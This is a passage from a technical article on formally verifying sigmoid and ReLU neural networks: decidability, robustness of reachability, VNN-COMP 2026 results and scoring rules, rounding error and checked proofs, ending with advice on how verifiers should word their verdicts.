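A more general method works for every sigmoid network. The solver chooses a small η and sets L = ln(1/η). If the total entering a first-layer neuron is above L, the neuron's output is within η of 1, and if the total is below −L, the output is within η of 0. Each total can be above L, below −L or in between, so a first layer of k neurons gives 3ᵏ cases. In each case, the totals between −L and L form a bounded polytope, which linear programming can describe. The rest of the network then has a bounded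 input region, so the interval search can run on it. If the bounds are inconclusive, the solver chooses a smaller η and a finer grid. This eventually settles every query in which the least upper bound differs from the threshold, so unbounded inputs are not a source of undecidability for sigmoid networks.

It is undecidable whether a function of one variable that combines polynomials with sine has a root on the real line, and Franek and Krcal observe that this remains true if the root must survive perturbations. Sine repeats forever, so a formula can use it to force a variable close to a whole number. A polynomial with whole-number coefficients takes whole-number values at whole numbers, so it is either 0 or at least 1 in absolute value. This gap gives the encoding a margin against perturbations. A sigmoid rises once and then levels off, so it can't pick out infinitely many separate points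 this way.

### Networks that run repeatedly

A controller runs repeatedly, and each output influences the next input. If N describes one complete step, the state follows xₖ₊₁ = N(xₖ). The question is whether some starting state in a given region ever leads to an unsafe state.

If the number of steps has a limit, we can chain that many copies of N and treat them as one deep network. The interval search then works as before, although the bound on the slope multiplies with every copy. This approach fails if the number of steps has no limit, because no finite number of copies is enough.

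Sometimes a single bound covers all future steps. Let xₖ₊₁ = tanh(xₖ) with x₀ = 1, and suppose states at or below −0.5 are unsafe. Because tanh maps [−0.5, 1] into the smaller interval [−0.463, 0.762], the state never leaves [−0.5, 1] and never reaches −0.5. This remains true if a disturbance of up to 0.037 is added at every step.

If states at or below 0 are unsafe instead, the state still stays safe forever, and the query has a positive margin for any fixed number of steps. After 150 steps, for example, the state is still about 0.1. But the margin tends to zero as the number of steps grows, and a constant downward disturbance ε, however small, brings the state to 0 within about 1/ε steps. The query without a time limit is therefore not robust, even though the query for any fixed number of steps is.

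For more complicated networks, removing the limit can make the problem undecidable. Bournez and colleagues studied repeated ReLU networks with no more than four neurons in any layer and found that the difficulty depends on how the limit is given:

| Limit on the number of steps | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| written in unary, so that 1,000 takes 1,000 symbols | NP-complete |
| written in binary, so that 1,000 takes ten digits | NEXP-complete |
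| none | undecidable |

NEXP is the exponential-time counterpart of NP, so checking a proposed solution may take exponential time. It appears here because a short binary number can stand for an enormous number of steps.

The proof builds a network that simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. The network stores the tape as numbers between 0 and 1, written in base 4, with the digit 1 for the symbol 0 and the digit 3 for the symbol 1. For example, a tape containing only the symbols 0, 1 is stored as 1/4 + 3/16 = 7/16. A number is at most 1/2 if its leading digit is 1 and at least 3/4 if its leading digit is 3, and this gap allows a continuous function to read the digit. Multiplying by 4 and subtracting the digit moves the machine to the next symbol. In the example, this gives 4 · 7/16 − 1 = 3/4, which stands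 for the single symbol 1.

One number stores the tape to the left of the machine, another stores the machine's internal state and the tape to the right, and a third is working space. The fourth marks starting states that don't encode a tape. Almost every point of a box is such a state, and a continuous function that maps these points to valid encodings must send them all to the same one. So the network checks each digit when the machine reaches it, and if the digit is invalid, the fourth number becomes positive and stays positive. For example, 1/8 is 0.02 in base 4. Its leading digit, 0, is invalid, so the fourth number rises to 1/2 at the first step. The run can then no longer enter the unsafe region, which contains only states in which this number is 0.

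This undecidability comes entirely from the unlimited number of steps, as in the halting problem. The network uses ReLU and rational weights rather than the exponential function, so a computer can carry out each step exactly, and the problem would remain undecidable even if Schanuel's conjecture were proved.

The simulation is also fragile. Each move along the tape multiplies errors by 4, so an error of 10⁻¹² exceeds 1 after 20 moves. Bournez and colleagues state that their simulation theorem is not a robustness property. But they also prove that approximating the worst output over all steps to within any error below 1/4 is still undecidable without a time limit. A repeated network therefore needs both a clear margin at the output and an answer that holds under small disturbances at every step.

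The construction needs a network that magnifies differences. Bournez and colleagues believe that the problem does not reach the higher levels of difficulty for networks that never increase the distance between two states, but they leave this open. The question is much easier if N maps a box into itself and shrinks all distances by a fixed factor below 1, because all trajectories then converge to the same fixed point. With a factor of 1/2 and a box of width 1, every state is within a millionth of that point after 20 steps. Unless the fixed point lies exactly on the edge of the unsafe region, only finitely many steps need checking.

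### Does noise make reachability decidable?

Verification tools often finished on systems from undecidable classes. Blanc and Bournez (2023) recount in *Measuring robustness of dynamical systems* how this led to a folklore conjecture that undecidability comes from sensitivity to tiny changes and never occurs in "real" systems. Researchers have since proved some versions of the conjecture and refuted others.

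A 1999 result by Fränzle supports the conjecture. According to *A Survey on Continuous Time Computations* (2009), he showed that safety is decidable for robust systems whose states lie in a closed and bounded region. A system is robust in this sense if it is unsafe, or if it stays safe under disturbances of some positive size.

For a sigmoid network N applied repeatedly on a box, a procedure of this kind can run two searches in parallel. One follows the system forward and looks for a clear violation. The other divides the box into small cells and draws an arrow from cell A to cell B if the interval bounds for N on A, widened by a small ε, overlap B. If no path of arrows leads from a starting cell to an unsafe cell, the network is safe at every step, even under disturbances smaller than ε. Otherwise the search repeats with smaller cells and a smaller ε. Each round ends because there are finitely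 many cells, even though the network can run for an unlimited number of steps.

Henzinger and Raskin (2000), in *Robust Undecidability of Timed and Hybrid Systems*, set out to refute the conjecture. They studied rectangular automata, hybrid systems in which each variable changes at a rate within a given interval and each switch requires the variables to lie within given intervals. Earlier undecidability proofs encoded a Turing machine's computation in one exact trajectory, which the slightest change in timing would disrupt. Henzinger and Raskin counted a state as reached only if a whole "tube" of trajectories with slightly different timings reaches it. For example, if two events must occur between 1 and 2 seconds apart, a trajectory whose only suitable gap is exactly 2 seconds no longer counts, because a tiny delay would break the rule. They encoded each computation in a tube of positive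 width and proved that reachability is still undecidable. They proved the same for automata whose intervals all exclude their endpoints.

In *Perturbed Turing Machines and Hybrid Systems*, Asarin and Bouajjani (2001) allowed a disturbance of up to ε at every step and asked which states remain reachable however small ε is. The systems they studied include piecewise affine maps on bounded domains, which apply a different linear rule on each of finitely many pieces. ReLU networks applied repeatedly on a box belong to this class. They concluded that "noise by itself does not make the reachability problem decidable". Noise does change which answer a program can confirm. Without noise, a program can confirm that a state is reachable, by running the system until it gets there. With arbitrarily small noise, it can instead confirm that a state is unreachable, by finding an ε and a grid that rule it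 out.

In their construction for Turing machines, noise can change symbols only on tape farther than some distance n from the machine's head, and smaller noise means a larger n. The construction starts with a machine that uses more and more tape if it never halts, and modifies it to accept only when it reads a special symbol that it never writes itself. If the original machine halts, it visits only a finite stretch of tape, and sufficiently distant noise never affects it, so it does not accept. If it runs forever, it eventually reaches a place where noise has written the special symbol, and it accepts. Deciding acceptance under arbitrarily small noise would therefore solve the halting problem.

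If noise doesn't change which states are reachable, a program can confirm both yes and no answers, so reachability is decidable. Asarin and Bouajjani call such systems robust and show that every Turing machine that always halts is robust.

Henzinger and Raskin's theorem doesn't contradict this, because they changed the meaning of "reached" and kept every system, whereas Fränzle excluded the systems whose safety is fragile. With tubes or open intervals, sufficiently small changes never alter a yes answer but can alter a no answer, just as for network queries with a strict inequality. On a bounded state space, the undecidability that Henzinger and Raskin found must therefore come from systems that are safe only without noise. Whether this refutes the conjecture depends on whether one regards such systems as real. Fränzle's definition is more relevant for a controller that has to work in the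 physical world, since nobody would want to certify a system that any disturbance could make unsafe.

Gao, Kong and colleagues (2014) avoided the dispute in *δ-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems* by limiting the time, the number of switches and the range of the variables. Exact reachability is undecidable even for simple hybrid systems with such limits, so their tool dReach makes δ-decisions. Only its "safe" answers are exact, and they hold only within the limits.

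More recent work keeps time unlimited and measures how much noise a system can withstand. Blanc and Bournez extended the positive result to general systems whose rules a computer can approximate to any accuracy, including sigmoid networks applied repeatedly. They also showed that the size of the tolerable noise determines how much memory the decision needs. Suppose noise of size 2^(−q(n)), where q is a polynomial, doesn't change the answers to questions whose description has length n. If the rule can also be computed efficiently and has a locally bounded slope on a box, reachability is in PSPACE.

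The method uses a grid as fine as the noise. The grid has exponentially many cells, but the position of one cell takes only about d · q(n) binary digits in d dimensions. To check whether a path of at most 2ᵗ steps connects two cells, a program tries every cell as a possible midpoint and checks each half of the path in the same way. It reuses the memory from one half for the other, so it never has to store the whole grid. Blanc (2026) proved in *PSPACE-Completeness of the Reachability Relation of Robust Dynamical Systems* that the problem is also PSPACE-hard, so this polynomial-space bound can't be improved in general. Robustness therefore makes reachability over unlimited time decidable, but deciding it may take a lot of computation.

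Even a well-behaved system can fail to be robust if the target is badly chosen. Blanc's definition covers single-point targets. Starting from 1, the rule xₖ₊₁ = xₖ/2 never reaches exactly 0, but arbitrarily small noise can make it do so, so reachability of 0 isn't robust. If the target is instead the interval from −0.01 to 0.01, the state enters it at the seventh step, and small enough noise doesn't change that, so a simulation can answer the question.

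## What may a verification tool claim when the margin is small?

For a network that runs once on inputs from a box, the interval search settles every query that has a positive margin. Working verification tools compute tighter bounds than that search, which makes them much faster. Unlike the search, most of them also calculate with rounded numbers and don't track the rounding error, so their verdicts are less certain close to a threshold.

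The best public evidence on how verification tools perform comes from an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for thirteen tools on more than 3,600 queries, or "instances".

### Splitting a sigmoid

The winner was α,β-CROWN, whose linear bounds account for different neurons depending on the same inputs. If the bounds don't settle a query, the tool splits it into two subproblems and bounds each again, a method called branch and bound.

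For ReLU networks, the splitting ends because each split fixes which of its two linear pieces one neuron uses, and once all the neurons are split, linear programming can decide each remaining case. This is how the standard algorithm works, which *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets out to speed up.

The specification in that paper requires some function of the output to be greater than 0, but the printed algorithm rejects a subproblem only if its bound is less than 0. If the function's smallest value is exactly 0, the algorithm returns "true" for a property that is false.

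α,β-CROWN also branches on smooth activations, using an extension called GenBaB. The natural way to split a sigmoid neuron is to divide the range of its input, for example from [0, 2] into [0, 1] and [1, 2]. On a range of width w, the straight line between the ends of the curve differs from σ by at most about 0.012 · w². This is about 0.048 for a width of 2, 0.012 for a width of 1 and 0.003 for a width of 1/2. Each halving divides the error by four, whereas it only halves the width of a plain interval bound. But the error never reaches zero, so there is no last split.

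Branch and bound on sigmoids therefore has the same limits as the interval search. It can settle every robust query if it keeps splitting every neuron's range and solves the linear subproblems accurately enough, but it may run forever on a tie.

### What developers say about completeness

The competition reports reproduce the developers' own descriptions of their tools. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), PyRAT's developers call it complete for ReLU-based networks, meaning that it always reaches a verdict given enough time. They make no such claim for sigmoid and softmax, which PyRAT also handles. The developers of nnenum likewise mention completeness only for ReLU networks. The α,β-CROWN team lists sigmoid and tanh as supported but doesn't describe the tool as complete for them.

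Other descriptions are looser. The developers of Vibecheck, which came second and which they wrote with an AI coding assistant in two months, call it a "decision procedure for neural networks". That term is too strong for deep sigmoid networks, and Vibecheck also competed on networks that contain sines and cosines. Tsao and Talbot, in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, write that Marabou, NeuralSAT, PyRAT and α,β-CROWN all claim soundness and completeness in theory, without restricting this to any activation. (A sound verifier never calls an unsafe network safe.)

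Some tools answer "safe" without a proof. SobolBox samples the network, uses optimization to push the most extreme outputs further, and answers "safe" if none of them is a violation. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". One of the methods in NNV, another competitor, gives only probabilistic guarantees.

### Results on sigmoid benchmarks

Four of the 2026 benchmarks include sigmoids, according to the organisers' overview. The table shows how many instances each of the top four tools scored on.

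| Benchmark | Instances | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | NeuralSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted digits (dist_shift) | 72 | 72 | 72 | 72 | 72 |
| Power grid (ml4acopf) | 69 | 68 | 66 | 40 | 48 |
| Databases and video streaming (nn4sys) | 194 | 194 | 184 | 163 | 121 |
| Object detection (yolo) | 72 | 66 | 64 | 50 | 64 |
| Total | 407 | 400 | 386 | 325 | 305 |

All four benchmarks mix sigmoids with ReLU, and the overview lists no tanh networks. The entry for yolo may be unreliable, since its row gives an input size that can't be right for its images. The top four tools received no penalties on these benchmarks, so the instances they didn't solve were timeouts, crashes or answers of "unknown", which all score zero.

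Many of these queries do not have a small margin. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple baseline that tries one standard attack and then computes linear bounds without splitting, settled 61 of the 72 dist_shift instances.

Of the 400 answers from α,β-CROWN, 386 are "safe" verdicts and 14 are violations. Anyone can check a violation by running the network on the counterexample, but a "safe" verdict is harder to confirm. Nobody knows the true answer for most instances, so the organisers accept a "safe" verdict unless another tool produces a valid counterexample.

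A benchmark of small vision transformers shows how little this rule can detect. These networks contain softmax, which, like the sigmoid, is built from exponentials. The tool ACT scored on all 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN scored on 123. The benchmark's designers removed most instances with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers. The scores don't show whether ACT's result reflects a real advance or a faulty bound.

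### Which counterexamples count

A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for an incorrect one. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply an input that demonstrates it.

Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that met the conditions only up to a fixed tolerance. One tool could then prove a property while another "violated" it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the organisers changed the rules:

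- The input must lie exactly within the specified region.
- The organisers compute the output themselves, using a fixed version of a standard program on a CPU.
- If that output meets the unsafe condition exactly, the counterexample is valid and refutes any "safe" verdict.
- If the output misses the condition by at most 10⁻⁴, the counterexample earns full points but refutes nothing.

The last case resembles the answer "δ-satisfiable" with δ = 10⁻⁴, except that here an actual input accompanies it.

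This rule seems to have mattered in 2026. On a cruise-control benchmark with 50 instances, α,β-CROWN earned points for 34 proofs of safety, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each earned points for 17 violations. These add up to 51, so at least one instance earned points for both answers. Under the rules, this can happen only if the counterexample was valid only within the tolerance. The organisers had not yet received a description of this benchmark, so it is unclear which activation functions its networks use.

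The effect of an absolute tolerance also depends on the units of the output. Multiplying the output and the threshold by 1,000 leaves the property unchanged but multiplies the margin by 1,000, so a miss of 0.00005 that was within the tolerance becomes a miss of 0.05 that exceeds it.

The exact check is also limited because the organisers' program rounds its calculations. One tool might correctly prove that the network stays below the threshold in real arithmetic, while another finds an input for which the rounded calculation reaches it. The first tool would then lose 150 points despite its correct proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that no fixed program can settle such borderline cases independently of the implementation.

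### A benchmark made of ties

Most benchmarks are unlikely to contain exact ties. One uses random thresholds. Another, on Lyapunov functions, covers only rings around the equilibrium, which excludes the point where a tie is unavoidable.

The SAT ReLU benchmark is an exception. It translates 100 logical formulas into ReLU networks, 50 of them satisfiable and 50 not, so the correct answers are known. Each input should be 0 or 1 but may take any value in between. The benchmark excludes those values by adding a second output, y₂, that is positive whenever some input is not 0 or 1, and by requiring y₂ ≤ 0 for a violation.

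Since y₂ is continuous, it can't be negative when all the inputs are 0 or 1 either. Every violation therefore has y₂ = 0 exactly, and raising y₂ by any positive amount would remove all the violations. So all 50 queries with the answer yes are boundary queries.

Eight tools nevertheless found all 50 violations in 2026. They could do so because the violations lie at corners of the box, whose coordinates are 0 and 1, and a computer can represent both exactly. But tools also made errors on this benchmark that were rare elsewhere. SuperSimple received 14 penalties and another tool, CORA, received one, and neither was penalized on any other benchmark in the main track.

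Tsao and Talbot tested nine of these instances with the tools' built-in attacks switched off. Two small satisfiable instances caused wrong answers. α,β-CROWN reported both as safe on a CPU and one of them as safe on a GPU, and PyRAT reported both as safe on a GPU. α,β-CROWN had made no errors on the benchmark in the 2025 competition, where attacks were allowed.

Tsao and Talbot attribute the errors to rounding. The experiment doesn't isolate that cause, because a tool that treated "≤ 0" as "< 0" would also miss these violations, even with exact arithmetic. The errors show that a "safe" verdict can be wrong when the margin is zero, but they provide no evidence of errors when the margin is large.

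### From real numbers to the deployed network

Rounding widens the boundary beyond exact ties, because a deployed network computes a slightly different function from the one in the proof.

Computers usually store a network's numbers in single precision, with 24 significant binary digits. Each basic operation can then introduce a relative error of up to u = 2⁻²⁴, about 6 × 10⁻⁸. The result can also depend on the order of the additions, which may differ between machines.

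Let N be the network in real arithmetic and F the network as the computer runs it. Suppose that F(x) and N(x) differ by at most ρ for every input x in the box that the computer can represent. If a tool has proved that N(x) ≤ c − m on the whole box, then

F(x) ≤ N(x) + ρ ≤ c − m + ρ

This is below c whenever m is greater than ρ, so a "safe" verdict carries over to the deployed network if the proven margin is larger than a proven bound on the rounding error.

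The earlier example N(x) = σ(4x − 1) − σ(4x − 3) on [0, 1] is small enough to calculate ρ by hand in single precision:

1. Multiplying x by 4 is exact.
2. Subtracting 1 or 3 gives a number between −3 and 3, with an error of at most 3u.
3. The slope of σ is at most 1/4, so this contributes at most 0.75u to each sigmoid.
4. Suppose that the software's own sigmoid function is accurate to within 4u. Each of the two terms is then off by at most 4.75u.
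5. The final subtraction gives a result below 0.5 and adds at most 0.5u.

The total is ρ = 10u, or about 6 × 10⁻⁷. The true maximum of N is about 0.46211716. For a threshold of 0.4622, the margin is about 8 × 10⁻⁵, which is much larger than ρ, so a proof that N is safe with nearly this margin also shows that F is safe. For a threshold of 0.4621172, the margin is only about 4 × 10⁻⁸, which is smaller than ρ. The interval search can still prove that N is safe, but the proof doesn't show that F is. In double precision, with 53 binary digits and a sigmoid whose error is the same multiple of u, ρ falls to about 10⁻¹⁵, and the proof again shows that F is safe.

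Larger networks need larger margins. Suppose each neuron sums 1,000 products and its weights have absolute values totaling 12. With activations between 0 and 1, the worst-case rounding error of the sum is about 1,000 · 12 · u, or 0.0007, in whatever order the computer adds. The sigmoid reduces this to about 0.00018. In a chain of five such layers, each of which can triple earlier errors, the bound grows to about 0.02. A query with a margin of 0.01 is robust in the mathematical sense, but this bound doesn't guarantee that its verdict also holds for the network as computed with rounding. Actual rounding errors are usually much smaller because many cancel, but a proof can't rely on that.

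The two networks can also differ for reasons other than rounding. George, Cruden and colleagues (2026), in *TORCHLEAN*, point out that developers usually export a network to another format before verifying it, and that the conversion can change its behaviour. If the verified network has the wrong padding or preprocessing, a proof about it may be valid but doesn't cover the intended network, however large the numerical margin.

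### Finitely many inputs

Unlike its idealised version, a deployed network accepts only finitely many inputs. If the hardware, software and order of operations are fixed, a program can run the network on every input in the box and compare each output with the threshold. Verification of the deployed network is therefore decidable, even when an output exactly equals the threshold, and this does not depend on Schanuel's conjecture.

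Checking every possible input is practical only for networks with very few inputs. There are about 1.07 billion single-precision numbers between 0 and 1, so a computer that evaluates the network a billion times per second can check a one-input network in about a second. With two inputs there are about 10¹⁸ combinations, which would take 36 years.

Tools therefore still need bounds that cover many inputs at once, and they usually derive these bounds from the real-number version of the network. The results of enumeration also apply only to the implementation tested, because a different processor may add the numbers in another order and so compute a slightly different function.

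### Testing verifiers for unsound proofs

A benchmark with hidden counterexamples can expose some of the wrong proofs that ordinary scoring misses. The α,β-CROWN team designed SoundnessBench for this purpose, placing violations where standard attacks have difficulty finding them. In the 2025 version, described by Kaulen and colleagues, every instance had a counterexample, so any "safe" verdict was wrong. Only some of the 60 instances in the 2026 version contain a deliberately hidden violation.

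| Tool | Scored as safe | Scored as violated | Penalties | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 | 0 |
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 | 7 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 | 25 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 | 39 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 | 46 |
| N2v | 0 | 14 | 0 | 46 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 | 49 |

Even the winning tool received a penalty here, its only one in the main track. The organisers penalise both wrong verdicts and missing counterexamples, so a penalty doesn't always mean a tool gave a false proof. The tool Agate received 955 penalties across the main track, which its developer blames on a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples.

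SoundnessBench uses only ReLU networks. It tests how tools search and keep track of subproblems, but it would not reveal a mistake in the formulas they use to bound a sigmoid.

### Rigorous solvers and checked proofs

Rounding cannot cause wrong proofs if the solver rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, as the interval search does. This is called directed rounding, and Tsao and Talbot's solver JET uses it on both CPUs and GPUs.

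Like the interval search, JET splits the input box and tests midpoints, but it sets aside any sub-box still unsettled at a width of 10⁻⁶. If it sets any aside and finds no violation, it returns "unknown". The user can then repeat the search with a smaller width limit.

JET made no errors on the nine SAT ReLU instances, but it solved only two and timed out after five minutes on the other seven. NeuralSAT answered eight correctly and crashed on the ninth. Tsao and Talbot expect their method to extend to sigmoid and tanh but tested it only on ReLU.

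PyRAT also uses directed rounding, but only on CPUs, where it settled one of the nine instances. Its developers entered it on a machine without a GPU in 2025 and on one with a GPU in 2026, so it may have reached some of its 2026 verdicts without directed rounding.

Tsao and Talbot also question Gurobi, a commercial optimizer commonly used in verifiers. On a system of six trigonometric equations, three of the six values Gurobi returned lay outside the intervals that a rigorous solver had proved to contain the nearest solution. The discrepancies, at most about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, show that Gurobi's answers are not exact, but errors this small would affect a verdict only if the margin were similarly small or later calculations magnified them.

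A second remedy is to have the verifier output its proof so that a simpler program can check it. For the earlier proof that σ(4x − 1) − σ(4x − 3) stays below 0.5, the checker only has to confirm that the eight pieces cover [0, 1] and that each upper bound is correct and below 0.5. This check doesn't depend on the program that chose the pieces being correct.

George and colleagues' system, TorchLean, does this kind of checking in the proof assistant Lean. The same network definition can be interpreted with real numbers, single-precision numbers or intervals, so a theorem can be stated for a specific version. Outside verifiers can supply bounds, which Lean checks against that definition. For functions such as exp, TorchLean can get rigorous bounds from specialised external software. It doesn't verify the GPU code that runs the network, and the correctness of that code is a stated assumption.

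A proof assistant can also check algebraic proofs, such as the earlier one that σ(x) + σ(−x) = 1.

Ladner and colleagues write that a longer-term goal for the competition is to have a proof for every "safe" verdict. Such proofs would matter most for verdicts like the 386 on the sigmoid benchmarks, which nobody can currently confirm by running the network.

### How to word a verdict

The competition reduces every result to "safe", "violated" or no answer. These words leave out the information that a user needs when the margin may be small. Three more precise claims cover the possible outcomes:

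| Claim | Evidence for the real-number network | When it holds for the deployed network |
|---|---|---|
| Safe with margin at least m | Rigorous bounds show N ≤ c − m on the whole box | If m exceeds a proven bound on the rounding error |
| Unsafe with this checked input | A rigorous lower bound on N at that input is at least c | If running the deployed network on that input also gives at least c |
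| Undecided at tolerance δ | The best output found is below c, the best upper bound is at least c, and they differ by at most δ | Only with the rounding error added to the tolerance |

The tool can make the first claim with almost no extra computation, because it already has the necessary bounds. In the proof with eight pieces, the largest upper bound is about 0.492, so the tool can report a margin of at least 0.008. The true margin is about 0.038, and further splitting would bring the reported value closer to it. But even 0.008 is more than 10,000 times the rounding error in single precision, which a user could not learn from a verdict of "safe" alone.

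For the second claim, the input must lie exactly in the box, and rounding it to a number the computer can represent may move it outside. The two checks can also disagree near the threshold. A user who cares about the deployed system should rely on the result of running that system, whereas a mathematical claim about N needs the rigorous lower bound.

"Undecided at tolerance δ" also proves that the network's largest output is within δ of the threshold c, so the output never reaches c + δ. For example, if the query "Can σ(x) + σ(−x) reach 1?" is undecided at a tolerance of 0.001, the sum stays below 1.001, which may be all the user needs to know.

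A tool should not use this wording after a timeout, because a timeout gives no information about the margin unless the tool also reports its bounds. JET's "unknown" has to be converted to a tolerance on the output, because its limit of 10⁻⁶ applies to the width of the input box. In a plain interval search, the output tolerance is this width multiplied by the slope constant K, or about 10⁻⁵ if K is 10.

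### "Complete for sigmoid networks"

Taken literally, this phrase claims a decision procedure. Nobody has one for two or more hidden layers, so no developer can justify the claim.

A justified claim would be that the tool "reaches a verdict on every query with a non-zero margin, given enough time and precision". The claim has to mention precision because a tool that always calculates in single precision can't separate the maximum from the threshold if the margin is smaller than its accumulated rounding error, however long it runs. The developers of such a tool would have to state the smallest margin for which they guarantee a verdict, which depends on the network.

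### "Sigmoid verification is impossible"

This claim is less accurate, because the exact problem is still open and the interval search settles the robust queries. In practice, the best tool scored on 400 of the 407 competition instances in the sigmoid benchmarks.

Running time is a more common obstacle than ties, and it affects ReLU networks too. A complete algorithm for these networks has long been known, but α,β-CROWN left 40 of 200 instances unanswered on the competition's cifar100 benchmark, which consists of ReLU image classifiers with 3,072 inputs.
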